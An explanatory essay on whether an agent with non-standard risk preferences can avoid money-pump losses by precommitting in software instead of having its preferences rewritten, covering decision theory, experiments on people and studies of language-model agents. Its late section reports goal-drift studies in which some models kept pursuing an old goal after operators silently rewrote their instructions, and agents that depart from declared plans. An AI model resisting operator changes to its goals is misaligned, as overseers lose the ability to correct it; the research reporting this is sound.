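# Can software precommitment replace rewriting an agent's risk preferences?

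## How can an unusual attitude to risk lead to a sure loss?

Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, an agent should choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Many people do not choose this way, and some philosophers and economists think no one has to, because an agent may reasonably care about how its good and bad outcomes are spread as well as about their average. The most widely discussed worry about such views in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* concerns sequences of choices. An agent whose attitude to risk departs from expected utility theory can end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even when it fully knows what lies ahead.

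One remedy is to rewrite the agent's preferences until they fit the theory. Another is to keep them and have the agent choose a whole plan at the start and stick to it. People find it hard to stick to a plan, and Ulysses had to be tied up to hear the sirens and still get home. An artificial agent may find it easier, because it might be able to bind its later choices through code. That would be a precommitment, an early step that removes or penalises later departures from a plan. Whether precommitment can replace rewriting depends first on how the loss arises.

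### Lotteries, utility and independence

A lottery, in this literature, is any list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A sure $100 counts as one, and so does an even chance of $300 or nothing. The prizes in a lottery may be further lotteries. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. If a lottery yields outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its expected utility is

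EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

An agent's preferences fit this formula, for some choice of u, exactly when they satisfy a few axioms. Most of these require the agent's ranking of lotteries to be complete and orderly. The disputed axiom is independence, which requires that mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the agent prefers.

In *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, a review of the economic literature, Lotito interprets the axiom using a coin toss. Suppose tails gives the agent some prize Q, while heads gives it a choice between lotteries A and B, and the agent must announce before the toss which lottery it will take on heads. The announcement matters only if the coin lands heads, and then the agent simply faces the choice between A and B. So it should announce whichever lottery it would pick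 if there were no coin, whatever Q is.

Independence is hard to reject when stated that way, but most people violate it in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* gives the following version.

- First choice: a 10% chance of $5 million, or an 11% chance of $1 million.
- Second choice: $1 million for sure, or an 89% chance of $1 million with a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

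Most people take the chance of $5 million in the first choice and the sure million in the second. No utilities make both choices maximise expected utility, because the first requires 0.10·u($5M) + 0.01·u($0) to be greater than 0.11·u($1M) and the second requires it to be smaller. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which pays nothing in the first choice and $1 million in the second. That shared chance corresponds to Q, and it changes what most people choose.

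One response keeps the theory and redescribes the outcomes. Perhaps getting nothing after turning down a sure million is worse than simply getting nothing, because of the regret. If the outcome's description includes that regret, the conflict disappears. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that the same move can explain away any violation of any theory of rationality, so without some limit on redescription the axioms would exclude nothing.

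### Weighting chances as well as outcomes

Buchak takes the Allais choices at face value. She thinks people have two separate reasons for caution, and that expected utility theory can represent only one. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy a second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather have $50 in hand than risk ending up with nothing. Both prefer a sure $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Expected utility theory has to explain both preferences the same way, with a utility function that flattens as money increases.

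That explanation goes badly wrong for Bob at higher stakes. Suppose an expected utility maximiser would, at every level of wealth, turn down a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that this person must also turn down a 50-50 bet to lose $1,000 or gain any amount, however large. Plenty of people would refuse the first bet, but presumably nobody would refuse the second if the possible gain were a billion dollars.

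Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, leaves u alone and adds a weighting function r that applies to probabilities. Put the outcomes in order from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ, and write Pᵢ for the probability of doing at least as well as xᵢ. Then

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P₃)·[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(Pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome, because the agent is certain to do at least that well. For each better outcome, it adds the gain in utility over the previous one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The function r never decreases, and has r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A convex function such as r(p) = p² reduces the weight of every probability between 0 and 1, so one half counts as a quarter and one quarter as a sixteenth. Suppose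 an agent whose utility equals the number of dollars it receives faces a lottery that pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼. The lottery's expected utility is 2, but its risk-weighted value under r(p) = p² is 1 + ¼·1 + ¹⁄₁₆·2 = 1.375.

John Quiggin had already published the formula in 1982 under the name anticipated utility. It belongs to a family that economists call rank-dependent, because the weight of an outcome depends on where it ranks among the others. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, treats Quiggin's theory and Buchak's as formally identical but different in purpose, since Quiggin's was meant to describe how people choose and Buchak's concerns what is rational.

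Whether r(p) = p² yields the Allais choices also depends on the agent's utilities. Let u($0) = 0, u($1M) = 1 and u($5M) = v. Preferring the chance at $5 million in the first choice requires 0.01·v > 0.0121, so v must be above 1.21. Preferring the sure million in the second requires 1 > 0.9801 + 0.01·(v − 1), so v must be below 2.99. An agent with this r that values $5 million twice as much as $1 million, for example, makes both of the usual choices. An agent whose utility is linear in dollars has v = 5 and gambles both times. It still violates independence, as the coin example below shows, but not with these sums.

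As long as r rises throughout, the agent values a lottery more when the chance of a good outcome improves, so in a single choice it never picks a lottery that is plainly worse than an available alternative. Any sure loss therefore has to come from making more than one choice.

### From one choice to two

Howard Raiffa, a pioneer of decision analysis, turned the Allais choices into a sequence in 1968, and Lotito retells it with clock times. An agent draws a ball from an urn that holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the ball is orange, the agent wins a prize Q, and if it is white, the agent chooses between $1 million for sure and a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. At 8.55 the agent announces what it will choose if it draws white. At 9.00 it draws a white ball, and at 9.05 it has to choose.

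An agent with the usual Allais preferences announces that it will take the sure million if Q is $1 million, and the lottery if Q is nothing. By 9.05 it can no longer get Q, and it faces the same two options in both versions. If it considers only those options, it will make the same choice in both, and in one of them that choice will contradict what it announced ten minutes earlier.

The mismatch is easier to follow with smaller numbers. Suppose the agent has r(p) = p² and utility equal to dollars. Option A is a sure $100, and option B is an even chance of $300 or nothing. A fair coin toss pays the agent $300 on tails and gives it a choice between A and B on heads. A plan specifies what to choose at every choice point that might come up. This example has one choice point, so there are two plans, "A on heads" and "B on heads".

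| Lottery | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|
| A alone | 100 |
| B alone | r(½)·300 = 75 |
| "A on heads", judged before the toss | 100 + r(½)·200 = 150 |
| "B on heads", judged before the toss | r(¾)·300 = 168.75 |

A scores 25 higher than B when each is offered alone, but before the toss, "B on heads" scores 18.75 higher than "A on heads". Mixing each option with $300 reverses the preference, which violates independence.

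The reversal occurs because squaring gives more weight to changes in probability near certainty. Moving from A to B always trades some chance of the first $100 for some chance of the next $200. Without the coin toss, the move lowers the probability of getting at least $100 from 1 to ½, so its weight drops from 1 to 0.25, a loss of 75. The chance of the next $200 rises from 0 to ½, a gain of 50. Before the toss, the probability of at least $100 falls only from 1 to ¾, because tails pays out regardless. Its weight falls from 1 to 0.5625, a loss of 43.75. The probability of the next $200 rises from ½ to ¾, and its weight from 0.25 to 0.5625, a gain of 62.5. The possible $300 on tails makes the gamble on heads look like a smaller part of the whole, so the agent is more willing to take it.

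An expected utility maximiser cannot reverse its preference like this. If its utility equals the dollar amount, it prefers B both times, because B's expected value is higher both when the choice is considered alone ($150 against $100) and before the toss ($225 against $200). An agent whose utility is the square root of the dollar amount is cautious enough to prefer A both times.

### Three ways through the tree

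A money pump is a sequence of choices, known to the agent, in which the agent pays for something it could have kept for free. The agent must know the sequence because losing to a swindler who has more information need not show that the agent is irrational. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson builds pumps against violations of several axioms of expected utility theory, and the pump for independence fits the coin example exactly.

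The agent starts with a ticket that pays $300 if a coin lands tails and B, a gamble settled by a second coin, if it lands heads. If the first coin lands heads, a dealer will offer to let the agent swap B for A. Before the first toss, the dealer also offers to exchange the ticket, for a fee f, for one with the same prizes but no later swap. The agent knows all of this in advance. A decision tree is a diagram of such a sequence of choices and chance events, with an outcome at the end of each path.

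```
FIRST CHOICE
 |
 |-- pay f ---------- coin --- tails:  $300 - f
 |                        \--- heads:  B - f   ($300 - f, or -f)
 |
 \-- keep ticket ---- coin --- tails:  $300
                          \--- heads:  SECOND CHOICE


|-- keep B:      $300 or $0


\-- swap for A:  $100
```

What happens next depends on how the agent handles a sequence of choices, and there are three main approaches.

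*Naive choice* means picking whichever plan looks best now, without considering whether one will carry it out. In this tree the best plan is to keep the ticket and then keep B, worth 168.75, so the naive agent turns the dealer down. When the coin lands heads, the agent now values A at 100 and B at 75, so it swaps B for A. It has paid no fee, but in effect it has held the ticket "A on heads" all along, which it valued at only 150.

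A slightly different dealer can make the agent lose money however the coin lands. Suppose the agent starts with a ticket that pays $300 on tails and A on heads, and the dealer offers to replace A with B for $10. The agent accepts, since 158.75 is more than 150. If the coin lands heads, the dealer offers to turn B back into A for another $10. The agent accepts again, since 90 is more than 75. It ends up with what it would have had without trading, minus $10 on tails or $20 on heads.

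This crude pump convinces hardly anyone, because an agent that can see the second trade coming will refuse the first. In *sophisticated choice*, the agent uses this foresight to predict its later choices and picks the best first step given those predictions. It does this by backward induction, starting at the end of the tree and working towards the beginning. In the original tree, this works as follows.

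1. After heads, the $300 on tails is gone. The options are A at 100 and B at 75, so the agent predicts that it will swap.
2. Given that prediction, keeping the ticket amounts to $300 on tails and $100 on heads. That is worth 150.
3. Paying the fee amounts to "B on heads" with f taken off every outcome. Since utility equals dollars, that is worth 168.75 − f.
4. The agent pays whenever 168.75 − f is greater than 150, which means for any fee below $18.75.

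Suppose the fee is $10. If the agent had refused both of the dealer's offers, it would have $300 on tails, $300 if heads came up and B won, and $0 if heads came up and B lost. Instead it has $290, $290 and −$10. It is $10 worse off in every state than under a free plan that was available from the start.

The loss is sure only by that comparison. An agent that pays $10 still ends up with $290 three times out of four, and if B wins, it does much better than it would have with A. The complaint is that it paid $10 for the same prizes it already held.

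Gustafsson accepts that, in pumps of this kind, paying is the rational first step for someone with these preferences, and he takes that as evidence against the preferences. The agent prefers "B on heads" but knows that it will not go through with it, so it pays the dealer for protection from its own later choice. In effect, $18.75 is the most the agent would pay for a precommitment in this tree. If it could supply one itself for less, the dealer would have to lower the price.

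This backward induction argument needs no assumptions about what the agent does after a mistake, because the recommended move, paying, leaves it with nothing further to decide. The argument is therefore little affected by critics of backward induction who question why an agent should keep trusting its own rationality at points it could reach only by an irrational move. Suppose that keeping the ticket were a rational first step. Then the agent would still be rational after heads and would swap for A, which makes keeping the ticket worth 150. Paying is worth more, so keeping the ticket is not rational.

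*Resolute choice* means picking the best plan at the start and carrying it out, even where one would choose otherwise without the plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen gave the fullest account of this approach in 1990. The resolute agent pays nothing, because it keeps its ticket and, if the coin lands heads, keeps B. It does so even though it would have taken A if someone had offered it the same two lotteries with no plan in place.

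| Approach | Tails | Heads, B wins | Heads, B loses | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | $300 | $100 | $100 | 150 |
| Sophisticated (fee of $10) | $290 | $290 | −$10 | 158.75 |
| Resolute | $300 | $300 | $0 | 168.75 |

Before the toss, the agent ranks the resolute row highest. Critics reply that if the coin lands heads, the resolute agent either acts against its own preference or has acquired a new one.

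### Hammond's result

A result from the economist Peter Hammond in the 1980s leaves little hope that unusual attitudes to risk other than the one in the coin example can get through every tree safely. Hammond showed that two principles about choices in sequence, separability and dynamic consistency, together imply independence. Separability requires a choice to depend only on what can still be reached, and not on branches already ruled out. Dynamic consistency means still judging, at each later choice point, that the plan adopted at the start is the best way to continue.

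Suppose an agent prefers A to B when it faces the two alone. Now suppose that with probability p it will get to choose between A and B, and that otherwise it will get C. If the choice arises, C is no longer possible, so by separability the agent prefers A at that point, whatever C was. By dynamic consistency, the plan it judged best at the start must still be best then, so that plan must have been to take A. Judged from the start, the plan to take A is the lottery "A with probability p, otherwise C", and the alternative is "B with probability p, otherwise C". The agent therefore prefers the first lottery to the second. The same reasoning applies to any lotteries A, B and C and any p above zero, which is what independence requires.

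The argument, as Etchart-Vincent (2002) restates it in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the single lottery obtained by multiplying out the probabilities. The proof uses the last assumption in the step from plans to mixtures. A few economists have explored dropping it. Etchart-Vincent finds this approach original but awkward in practice, because the agent can then no longer evaluate a decision tree by ordinary probability calculation.

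That leaves the two main principles, and the agent with r(p) = p² has to break one of them. Naive and sophisticated agents both keep separability. Each of them, after heads, looks at 100 against 75 and goes for A, so neither still endorses the plan that was best before the toss. The naive agent finds this out too late, and the sophisticated one pays to avoid it. (The terminology varies. Lotito counts sophisticated agents as dynamically consistent, on the grounds that they always carry out the plan they settle on. But the plan they settle on is the best of those they expect to follow, which may be well short of the best available. Etchart-Vincent counts this as a failure of dynamic consistency.)

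The resolute agent gives up separability, because its choice after heads depends on what tails would have paid, even when its options after heads stay the same. If tails pays $300, the best plan is "B on heads", and the resolute agent keeps B. If tails pays nothing, "A on heads" is worth r(½)·100 = 25 and "B on heads" is worth r(¼)·300 = 18.75, so it takes A. It switches between them when tails pays $225. Two resolute agents with identical attitudes to risk could therefore face the same options at the second choice and choose differently because tails would have paid them different amounts.

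The dispute is over whether that is a defect. Gustafsson compares what the agent could have had to a sunk cost, and holds that only the options still open should guide a choice. The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that, for this kind of agent, a risk it has already run is over but still relevant. On his proposal, the agent at the second choice still evaluates the whole lottery, including tails, so it is still comparing 168.75 with 150. Separability is very natural for expected utility maximisers, who evaluate each branch on its own and add up the results. But someone who cares about the overall spread of outcomes never evaluated the branches that way, so an argument that starts from separability assumes most of what they deny.

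The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favors sophisticated choice on the usual reading of a decision tree, in which the agent is free at every choice point to act on the preferences it has at the time. It also suggests that defenders of resolute choice may have a different kind of tree in mind, where the later "choice points" are not really free choices. In the coin example, that would be a tree without the second choice, which is what the dealer was selling for up to $18.75.

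## How can a program bind its own later choices?

An agent may be able to remove the second choice itself, without the dealer. In the mid-1950s, two economists independently explained how having fewer options can leave someone better off. Robert Strotz studied a person whose preferences change predictably over time and who gains by limiting what their later self can do. Thomas Schelling studied bargaining, where a negotiator who visibly gives up the option of backing down can force the other side to give way.

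The agent in the coin example is in the situation that Strotz described. Before the toss, it wants to keep B if the coin lands heads, but it knows that once that happens it will want A. People in this situation often bind themselves badly. The economist Anett John found that 55% of those who signed up for a commitment savings product for low-income savers in the Philippines defaulted and lost money. The problem was worst among people who knew they had trouble saving but underestimated how much.

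A program may have more ways to bind itself than a person does. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, lists traditional methods such as leaving money in escrow, making a public commitment or tying oneself to the mast. He adds that agents with access to their own motives or decision algorithms could rewire themselves directly.

### Four ways to hold to a plan

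Suppose the agent in the coin example is a short program. If the coin lands heads, it runs three steps.

```
AFTER HEADS
  1. List the available options.       keep B, swap for A
  2. Score each option.                75, 100
  3. Carry out the highest scorer.     swap for A
```

Left alone, this program swaps. It can hold itself to "B on heads" by changing what happens at one or more of these steps.

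The most direct method is to remove the swap from the program's options. Suppose the dealer accepts a swap only if the agent signs it with a cryptographic key. Before the toss, the program deletes its key or asks the issuer to revoke it. After heads, the program still scores A at 100 and B at 75, as it did before, and would still swap if it could. It can also still do anything the key did not control, such as looking for another dealer who sells A, so the agent must close every route to A beforehand. The issuer can undo the lock by issuing a new key, but the program can undo it only if it kept a copy of the key or issues keys itself.

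A program can also leave the swap available but make it expensive by giving a deposit to an escrow holder, who returns the money unless the program swaps. The options and the scoring formula stay the same, but swapping now yields $100 minus the deposit. In this example, any deposit above $25 puts B ahead. For this to work, someone has to notice the swap, and the agent has to care about what it staked, which for a program might be computing time or its reputation instead of cash. The escrow holder can undo the arrangement by agreeing to return the deposit even after a swap.

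Another method takes the decision away from the agent. Before the toss, the program writes down its plan, "on heads, keep B", and passes it to a second program, the executor. When the coin lands heads, the executor looks up "heads" in the stored plan and keeps B, so none of the three steps above runs. The original program may still be running and may still rank A above B, but the executor does not read its output. Anyone who can edit the stored plan or replace the executor can undo the commitment.

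Developers of language-model agents already build software of this kind, though to get tasks done rather than to protect anyone's attitude to risk. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tests four kinds of executor. The "predefined" executor is the closest to a resolute agent, because it works from a complete plan that the model writes before starting, and it never replans.

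The remaining method changes the scoring step so that the program reads the history of the tree, and it locks nothing. Mark Machina proposed it, and *Are Bygones Bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2010) describes it as a back-tracking procedure. After heads, the program still scores the whole lottery, including tails, so it keeps B even though it could swap at any time. It doesn't need to have made a plan. When an agent follows the rule without one, decision theorists call its choice updateless.

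Anyone who can edit the code can undo the history-reading rule. Someone could also get around it without changing the code, by tampering with the program's record of the tree. The program keeps B only because tails would have paid $300. If someone changes that entry to anything below $225, the program will follow its rule correctly and swap B for A.

### Editing the preferences instead

Armstrong mentions rewiring an agent's motives and rewiring its decision algorithm together, but for this agent they lead to different behaviour. The history-reading rule changes the algorithm by applying the same r(p) = p² to a larger lottery. Rewiring the motives means changing the risk preferences, r. If the program replaces r(p) = p² with r(p) = p, it computes ordinary expected utility, and after heads it values B at 150 and A at 100. It then keeps B without surrendering a key, posting a deposit or consulting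 a stored plan.

Unlike the other four methods, editing the agent's risk preferences also changes its choices outside this tree. Suppose someone offers the agent A or B a week later, with no coin toss beforehand. The edited agent takes the gamble. An agent that used any of the other methods takes the sure $100, as it always would have, provided it treats the new offer as a fresh tree. Revoking a key for one dealer's swaps, for example, doesn't change how the agent scores lotteries elsewhere. An agent that likes its own attitude to risk therefore has a reason to prefer binding, if it can make the binding hold.

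### Deleting the lock

An agent that can easily restrict its later choices may be able to remove the restriction just as easily. Suppose the agent blocks the swap by adding the line "swaps allowed: no" to its own settings. After heads, it can still edit those settings, and A now outscores B by 25, so it changes the line back and swaps.

A sophisticated agent predicts that it will change the line in its settings if the coin lands heads. Keeping the ticket is therefore still worth only 150, and the agent goes back to paying the dealer. It could add a second line that forbids changes to the first, but it could change that line too. However many lines it adds, the series has to end in something the later agent either cannot rewrite or would not choose to.

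The history-reading rule and the edited preferences both work by removing any reason to switch back. After heads, a program that scores the whole tree still ranks B first, so it gains nothing by restoring its old scoring step. Similarly, an agent with r(p) = p has no reason to return to r(p) = p². This depends on the new rule also governing decisions about the code. Suppose a program reads the history when it picks an option, but has a separate maintenance routine that scores options by only what is still available. The old scoring step leads to A at 100 and the new one to B at 75, so the routine will restore the old step.

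Changes of this kind also depend on memory. Armstrong's consistency principle allows an agent to commit itself to a future decision if its future copy remembers the commitment and has the same preferences. In the thought experiment he discusses, a potion wipes the agent's memory. Restoring a backup would do the same to a program. A copy saved before the change has the old scoring step and the old r, and nothing commits it to the plan. A lock outside the program is more reliable here, because once the issuer revokes a key, it stays revoked whichever copy is running.

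### What makes a lock hard to remove

The other methods leave the later agent wanting A, so they need a restriction it can't undo. One way is to use an act that is far easier to do than to undo. A program can instantly delete a random 256-bit key that A requires, but recovering the key by guessing would take about 2²⁵⁵ attempts on average. However, programs are easy to copy, so deleting a key binds the agent only if no backup, log file or other running copy still has it. The agent may find it hard to be sure of this, let alone prove it to anyone else. Deleting the key also prevents the agent from doing anything else that requires it. The agent can limit that loss by using a separate key for each kind of action, but it has to set those up before it knows which actions it will want to give up.

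A program can also give someone else the power to release it from a commitment. Ulysses ordered his crew to ignore him if he asked to be untied. However, an outside party has to be paid, must know the plan well enough to recognise a breach, and may be careless or dishonest.

Even an honest escrow holder may agree to waive the penalty for a fee. Suppose the agent has left a $1,000 deposit, which the holder keeps if the agent swaps. After heads, the agent offers the holder $10 for permission to swap without losing the deposit. If the holder refuses, the agent will keep B and the holder will get nothing, so the holder gains $10 by agreeing. The agent gains too, because A minus $10 is worth 90 to it and B is worth 75. Raising the deposit to a million dollars does not help, since both would still gain the same amounts from the deal. It does help to use a holder with no discretion, such as an automatic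 system that neither side can alter, or one that would lose more than $25 in future business by being known to make such deals, since $25 is the most the agent would pay.

The agent can also put the executor on a separate machine where the agent has no write permission. That machine costs money to buy and run, and anyone with physical access can still interfere with it. If the plan contains a mistake, correcting it will be as hard for the agent as breaking the commitment.

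Separation also creates a risk of misunderstanding. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes language-model systems in which one agent plans and another acts. If the two disagree about the current state of the task, the actor may depart from the planner's intent or treat a feasible step as impossible. The paper's remedy is to have both agents report their view of the state in a shared format. An executor in the coin example has an easier job, but it still needs a reliable way to learn how the coin landed. If the agent is its only source of information, the agent can get out of the plan by lying.

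### Do people keep to plans without a lock?

Precommitment would be unnecessary if agents kept to their plans anyway. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, tested whether people do. They gave each of 71 subjects 27 problems. In each problem, the subject divided €40 between Left and Right. A computer then picked a side at random, with known odds, and the subject lost the money on the other side. The subject divided the remaining money between two further options, the computer picked again, and the subject's prize was the money on the option it picked. At the end, the experimenters paid out on one problem chosen at random.

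Subjects did not have to announce a plan, so Hey and Panaccione inferred their approaches from how they divided the money. Suppose the odds are 60 to 40 at every stage and a subject has one particular set of rank-dependent preferences, the family that includes Buchak's. A resolute subject with these preferences first puts €25.55 on the likelier side and, if that side wins, puts €18.33 of it on the likelier side again. A naive subject also starts with €25.55, but then considers the second stage afresh and splits the money evenly. A sophisticated subject expects to make that even split, and so puts only €20 on the likelier side at first. Hey and Panaccione also allowed for a myopic type, who treats the first stage as if it were the last. They fitted all four models to each subject's choices and recorded which fitted best.

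| Best-fitting type | All 71 subjects | The 35 who clearly violated expected utility theory |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 39 (55%) | 24 (69%) |
| Sophisticated | 16 (23%) | 7 (20%) |
| Naive | 9 (13%) | 2 (6%) |
| Myopic | 7 (10%) | 2 (6%) |

The right-hand column matters most here because an expected utility maximiser is not tempted to abandon a plan. Those 35 people were tempted, but most seem to have resisted.

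For about half of all subjects, however, the best-fitting type did not fit significantly better than the others at the 5% level. Among the 35, Hey and Panaccione could classify 24 at that level, and 18 of those were resolute. In tests on simulated subjects, their method classified all the resolute and naive ones correctly, but it misclassified 12% of the myopic ones as resolute. An earlier experiment by Hey, with a more complicated design, had found slightly more naive subjects than resolute ones. In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity* (2023), Caferra, Hey and colleagues repeated the two-stage design with unknown odds, and again a significant proportion of subjects showed no inconsistency.

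The experiment by Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer suggests the opposite. They tested separability directly by checking whether people choose differently after surviving a risk. Each of their 377 subjects faced a single task for real money. One group chose between £8 for sure and an 80% chance of £14. The other two groups faced the same choice only if they first survived a 75% risk of elimination. To survive, one of these groups had to pick a single safe square on a screen, and the other had to pick six in a row.

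| Before the choice | People who reached it | Took the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| No risk | 48 | 56% |
| One risk | 50 | 48% |
| Six risks | 46 | 52% |

The differences are well within what chance would produce. A history-reading agent in the second or third group would instead see a choice between a 25% chance of £8 and a 20% chance of £14. Most people find the gamble much more attractive when the odds are that low, and these subjects did too. In a questionnaire afterwards, 53% of them chose an 80% chance of £12 over £8 for sure, but 88% chose the riskier option when the experimenters divided both probabilities by 20. The answers of 55% of subjects violated independence in this usual direction. If many of them had been reading the history, gambling should have been far more common after the risk. When Cubitt and colleagues asked for reasons, only 4 of the 144 people who made the choice mentioned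 anything that had happened before it.

These results are hard to reconcile with most people being resolute. One possible explanation is that Hey and Panaccione's subjects had to divide their money before the first risk, which gave them a reason to think ahead, while the people in the later experiment had nothing to decide until the risk was over. People may carry out plans they had reason to make, but ignore the history when they have made no plan. Neither experiment tests this explanation. If it is right, a programmer would have to build in a history-reading rule rather than expect one by default.

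There is also some evidence that people dislike committing in advance. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, tested several principles of sequential choice with real money and found that subjects violated timing independence. Under this principle, it should not matter whether someone chooses before or after a risk has resolved.

In *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, Hey and Paradiso (1999) tried to measure how much the timing of a choice matters by having 40 students bid for the right to play various gambles. One gamble gave the student a 30% chance of choosing between £4 for sure and an 80% chance of £12. The average bid was £4.51 when students could wait to choose and £2.42 when they had to choose at the start. A resolute agent should bid the same for both versions, and a sophisticated agent should never bid less for the version that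 binds it to an early choice.

The size of that gap is not very reliable, because some bids were far higher than the gambles' likely returns. The better plan in that gamble pays £2.88 on average, well below £4.51. In another gamble, the better plan pays £2.40 on average, but the mean bid was £7.77 when students could wait. Bids on the remaining gamble were more sensible, all below the £3.36 that its better plan pays on average. There too, students bid much less when they had to choose at the start (£1.93 against £3.30).

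### Do language-model agents keep to plans without a lock?

Researchers have run many more trials on language models, but none of the studies below gives an agent preferences that violate independence. Their agents depart from plans because of long contexts, habits from training or pressure from other people's messages, not because an option that looked worse at the start has come to look better, as in the coin example. These studies can test whether putting a plan in a model's instructions is enough to make the model follow it.

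Agents often don't follow their own written plans. Oota and colleagues had three models write a plan for each task and then carry it out one action at a time, with the plan in view but nothing to enforce it. A checking program counted a run as faithful if the agent completed every checkable step in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between. On household tasks in a text-based simulation, web tasks and software repairs, the share of faithful runs ranged from 12% to 45%, depending on the model and the benchmark. On a second set of web tasks, it ranged from 42% to 68%.

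In the household tasks, agents kept to between 37% and 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. Part of that drop is expected, because missing one step means failing the whole plan. But an agent that followed each step 85% of the time would complete 44% of five-step plans and 32% of seven-step plans, which is a smaller drop than the one observed.

It is not always clear what counts as following a plan, though. On a sample of 100 runs, the checking program's agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges' agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.35.

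A separate executor keeps the steps in order by construction, and Oota and colleagues report large gains from using one. DeepSeek-V4's success rate on the household tasks rose from 48% to 92% with an executor that tries several plans and picks the best result, but only to 56% with the predefined executor, which follows one plan and never revises it. On software repairs, the same model went from 36% to 37%. A weaker model, Gemma-4-26B, gained much more from the predefined executor on the household tasks, going from 15% to 52%. So for the stronger model, most of the improvement on the household tasks came from something other than being held to a plan.

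An agent can do what its plan prescribes without the plan being the reason. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which agents built on four models tried to fix software bugs. The standard instructions set out a four-part plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and check the patch. In other runs, the instructions left out the plan, dropped or added parts, or changed the order. Without any plan, two of the four models still went through most of the same stages. Devstral-small, a model trained for coding, had seemed to follow the standard plan most closely of the four, but that plan happened to match what it tended to do anyway. When the instructions told it to patch the bug before reproducing it, it usually still reproduced the bug first.

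Liu and colleagues also tested a very mild form of binding, in which the software repeated the plan to the agent every five steps. DeepSeek-V3 then followed the plan more closely, while the other models' compliance stayed about the same. All four models fixed more bugs. Such reminders help an agent that has lost track of its plan, but they would not help the agent in the coin example, which remembers its plan and would rather have A.

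Deliberate pressure resembles temptation more closely. Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) introduced a test in which a model manages a stock portfolio with a fixed goal while news and messages push it towards a conflicting one. All the models tested tended to drift from the goal in long tasks with strong pressure.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on later models, though not today's. They told each model to maximise profit, then pressed it to cut emissions instead. They measured drift as roughly the share of the portfolio in stocks that served the wrong goal. Over 30 steps, drift stayed at or near zero for every model except the older GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then gave the newer models a portfolio that GPT-4o-mini had already let drift, along with the record of its decisions. Several continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini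 recovered consistently.

One version of the test resembles a plan with a branch. The model had to cut emissions until it reached a threshold, then switch to maximising profit. The newer models consistently detected when to switch, but some carried out only half of the change. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted noticeably after the threshold. When the models took over from GPT-4o-mini in this version, most put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the low-emission ones they already held.

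Menon and colleagues also changed the goal after 15 steps by rewriting the model's original instructions without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. Nobody had bound these two models to the old goal, but an operator who tried to change it by editing their instructions would have failed.

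## What does commitment cost, compared with rewriting?

A commitment has two costs. The setup cost is what an agent pays to put the commitment in place, even if nothing ever tests it. The lock strength is what the later agent would have to pay to break it. These can differ greatly. Deleting a key, for example, is easy but very hard to reverse. Rewriting also has a cost, because an agent with new preferences will sometimes choose what the old agent thought worse. The coin example is simple enough to state all of these costs in dollars.

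### Paying for a lock

Suppose that before the first toss, besides keeping its ticket or paying the dealer's fee f, the agent can also pay a setup cost c to make itself unable to swap later. If it commits, it holds "B on heads" with c subtracted from every outcome, which is worth 168.75 − c. The dealer's ticket is worth 168.75 − f, and keeping the original ticket without commitment is worth 150.

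The agent therefore makes its own commitment only if c is below both the fee and $18.75.

| Setup cost | Dealer's fee | What the agent does | Sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $10 | Binds itself | $2 |
| $12 | $10 | Pays the dealer | $10 |
| $12 | $25 | Binds itself | $12 |
| $20 | $25 | Neither, and swaps after heads | None |

The last column compares the agent's position with keeping both the ticket and B, which would have cost nothing. In the first three rows, the agent is poorer by the smaller of c and f however the coins land, and only a free commitment would remove that loss. In the last row, the agent has no sure loss, because swapping leaves it with $100 in the cases where B would have paid nothing. But judged before the toss, it is still $18.75 short of its best plan.

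The dealer is also selling a commitment device, which differs from a lock the agent makes itself only in its price and in who gets the money. So a cheap lock can save the agent money even if the agent never uses it. If the agent can bind itself for $2 and the dealer knows this, the dealer can't charge more than $2.

The loss is also limited. The agent in the coin example will never pay more than $18.75 in one tree, though it may pay again in the next. By contrast, *Money-Pump Arguments* includes a sequence of offers in which an agent with cyclic preferences (it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A) pays over $1,000,000 for something it already had.

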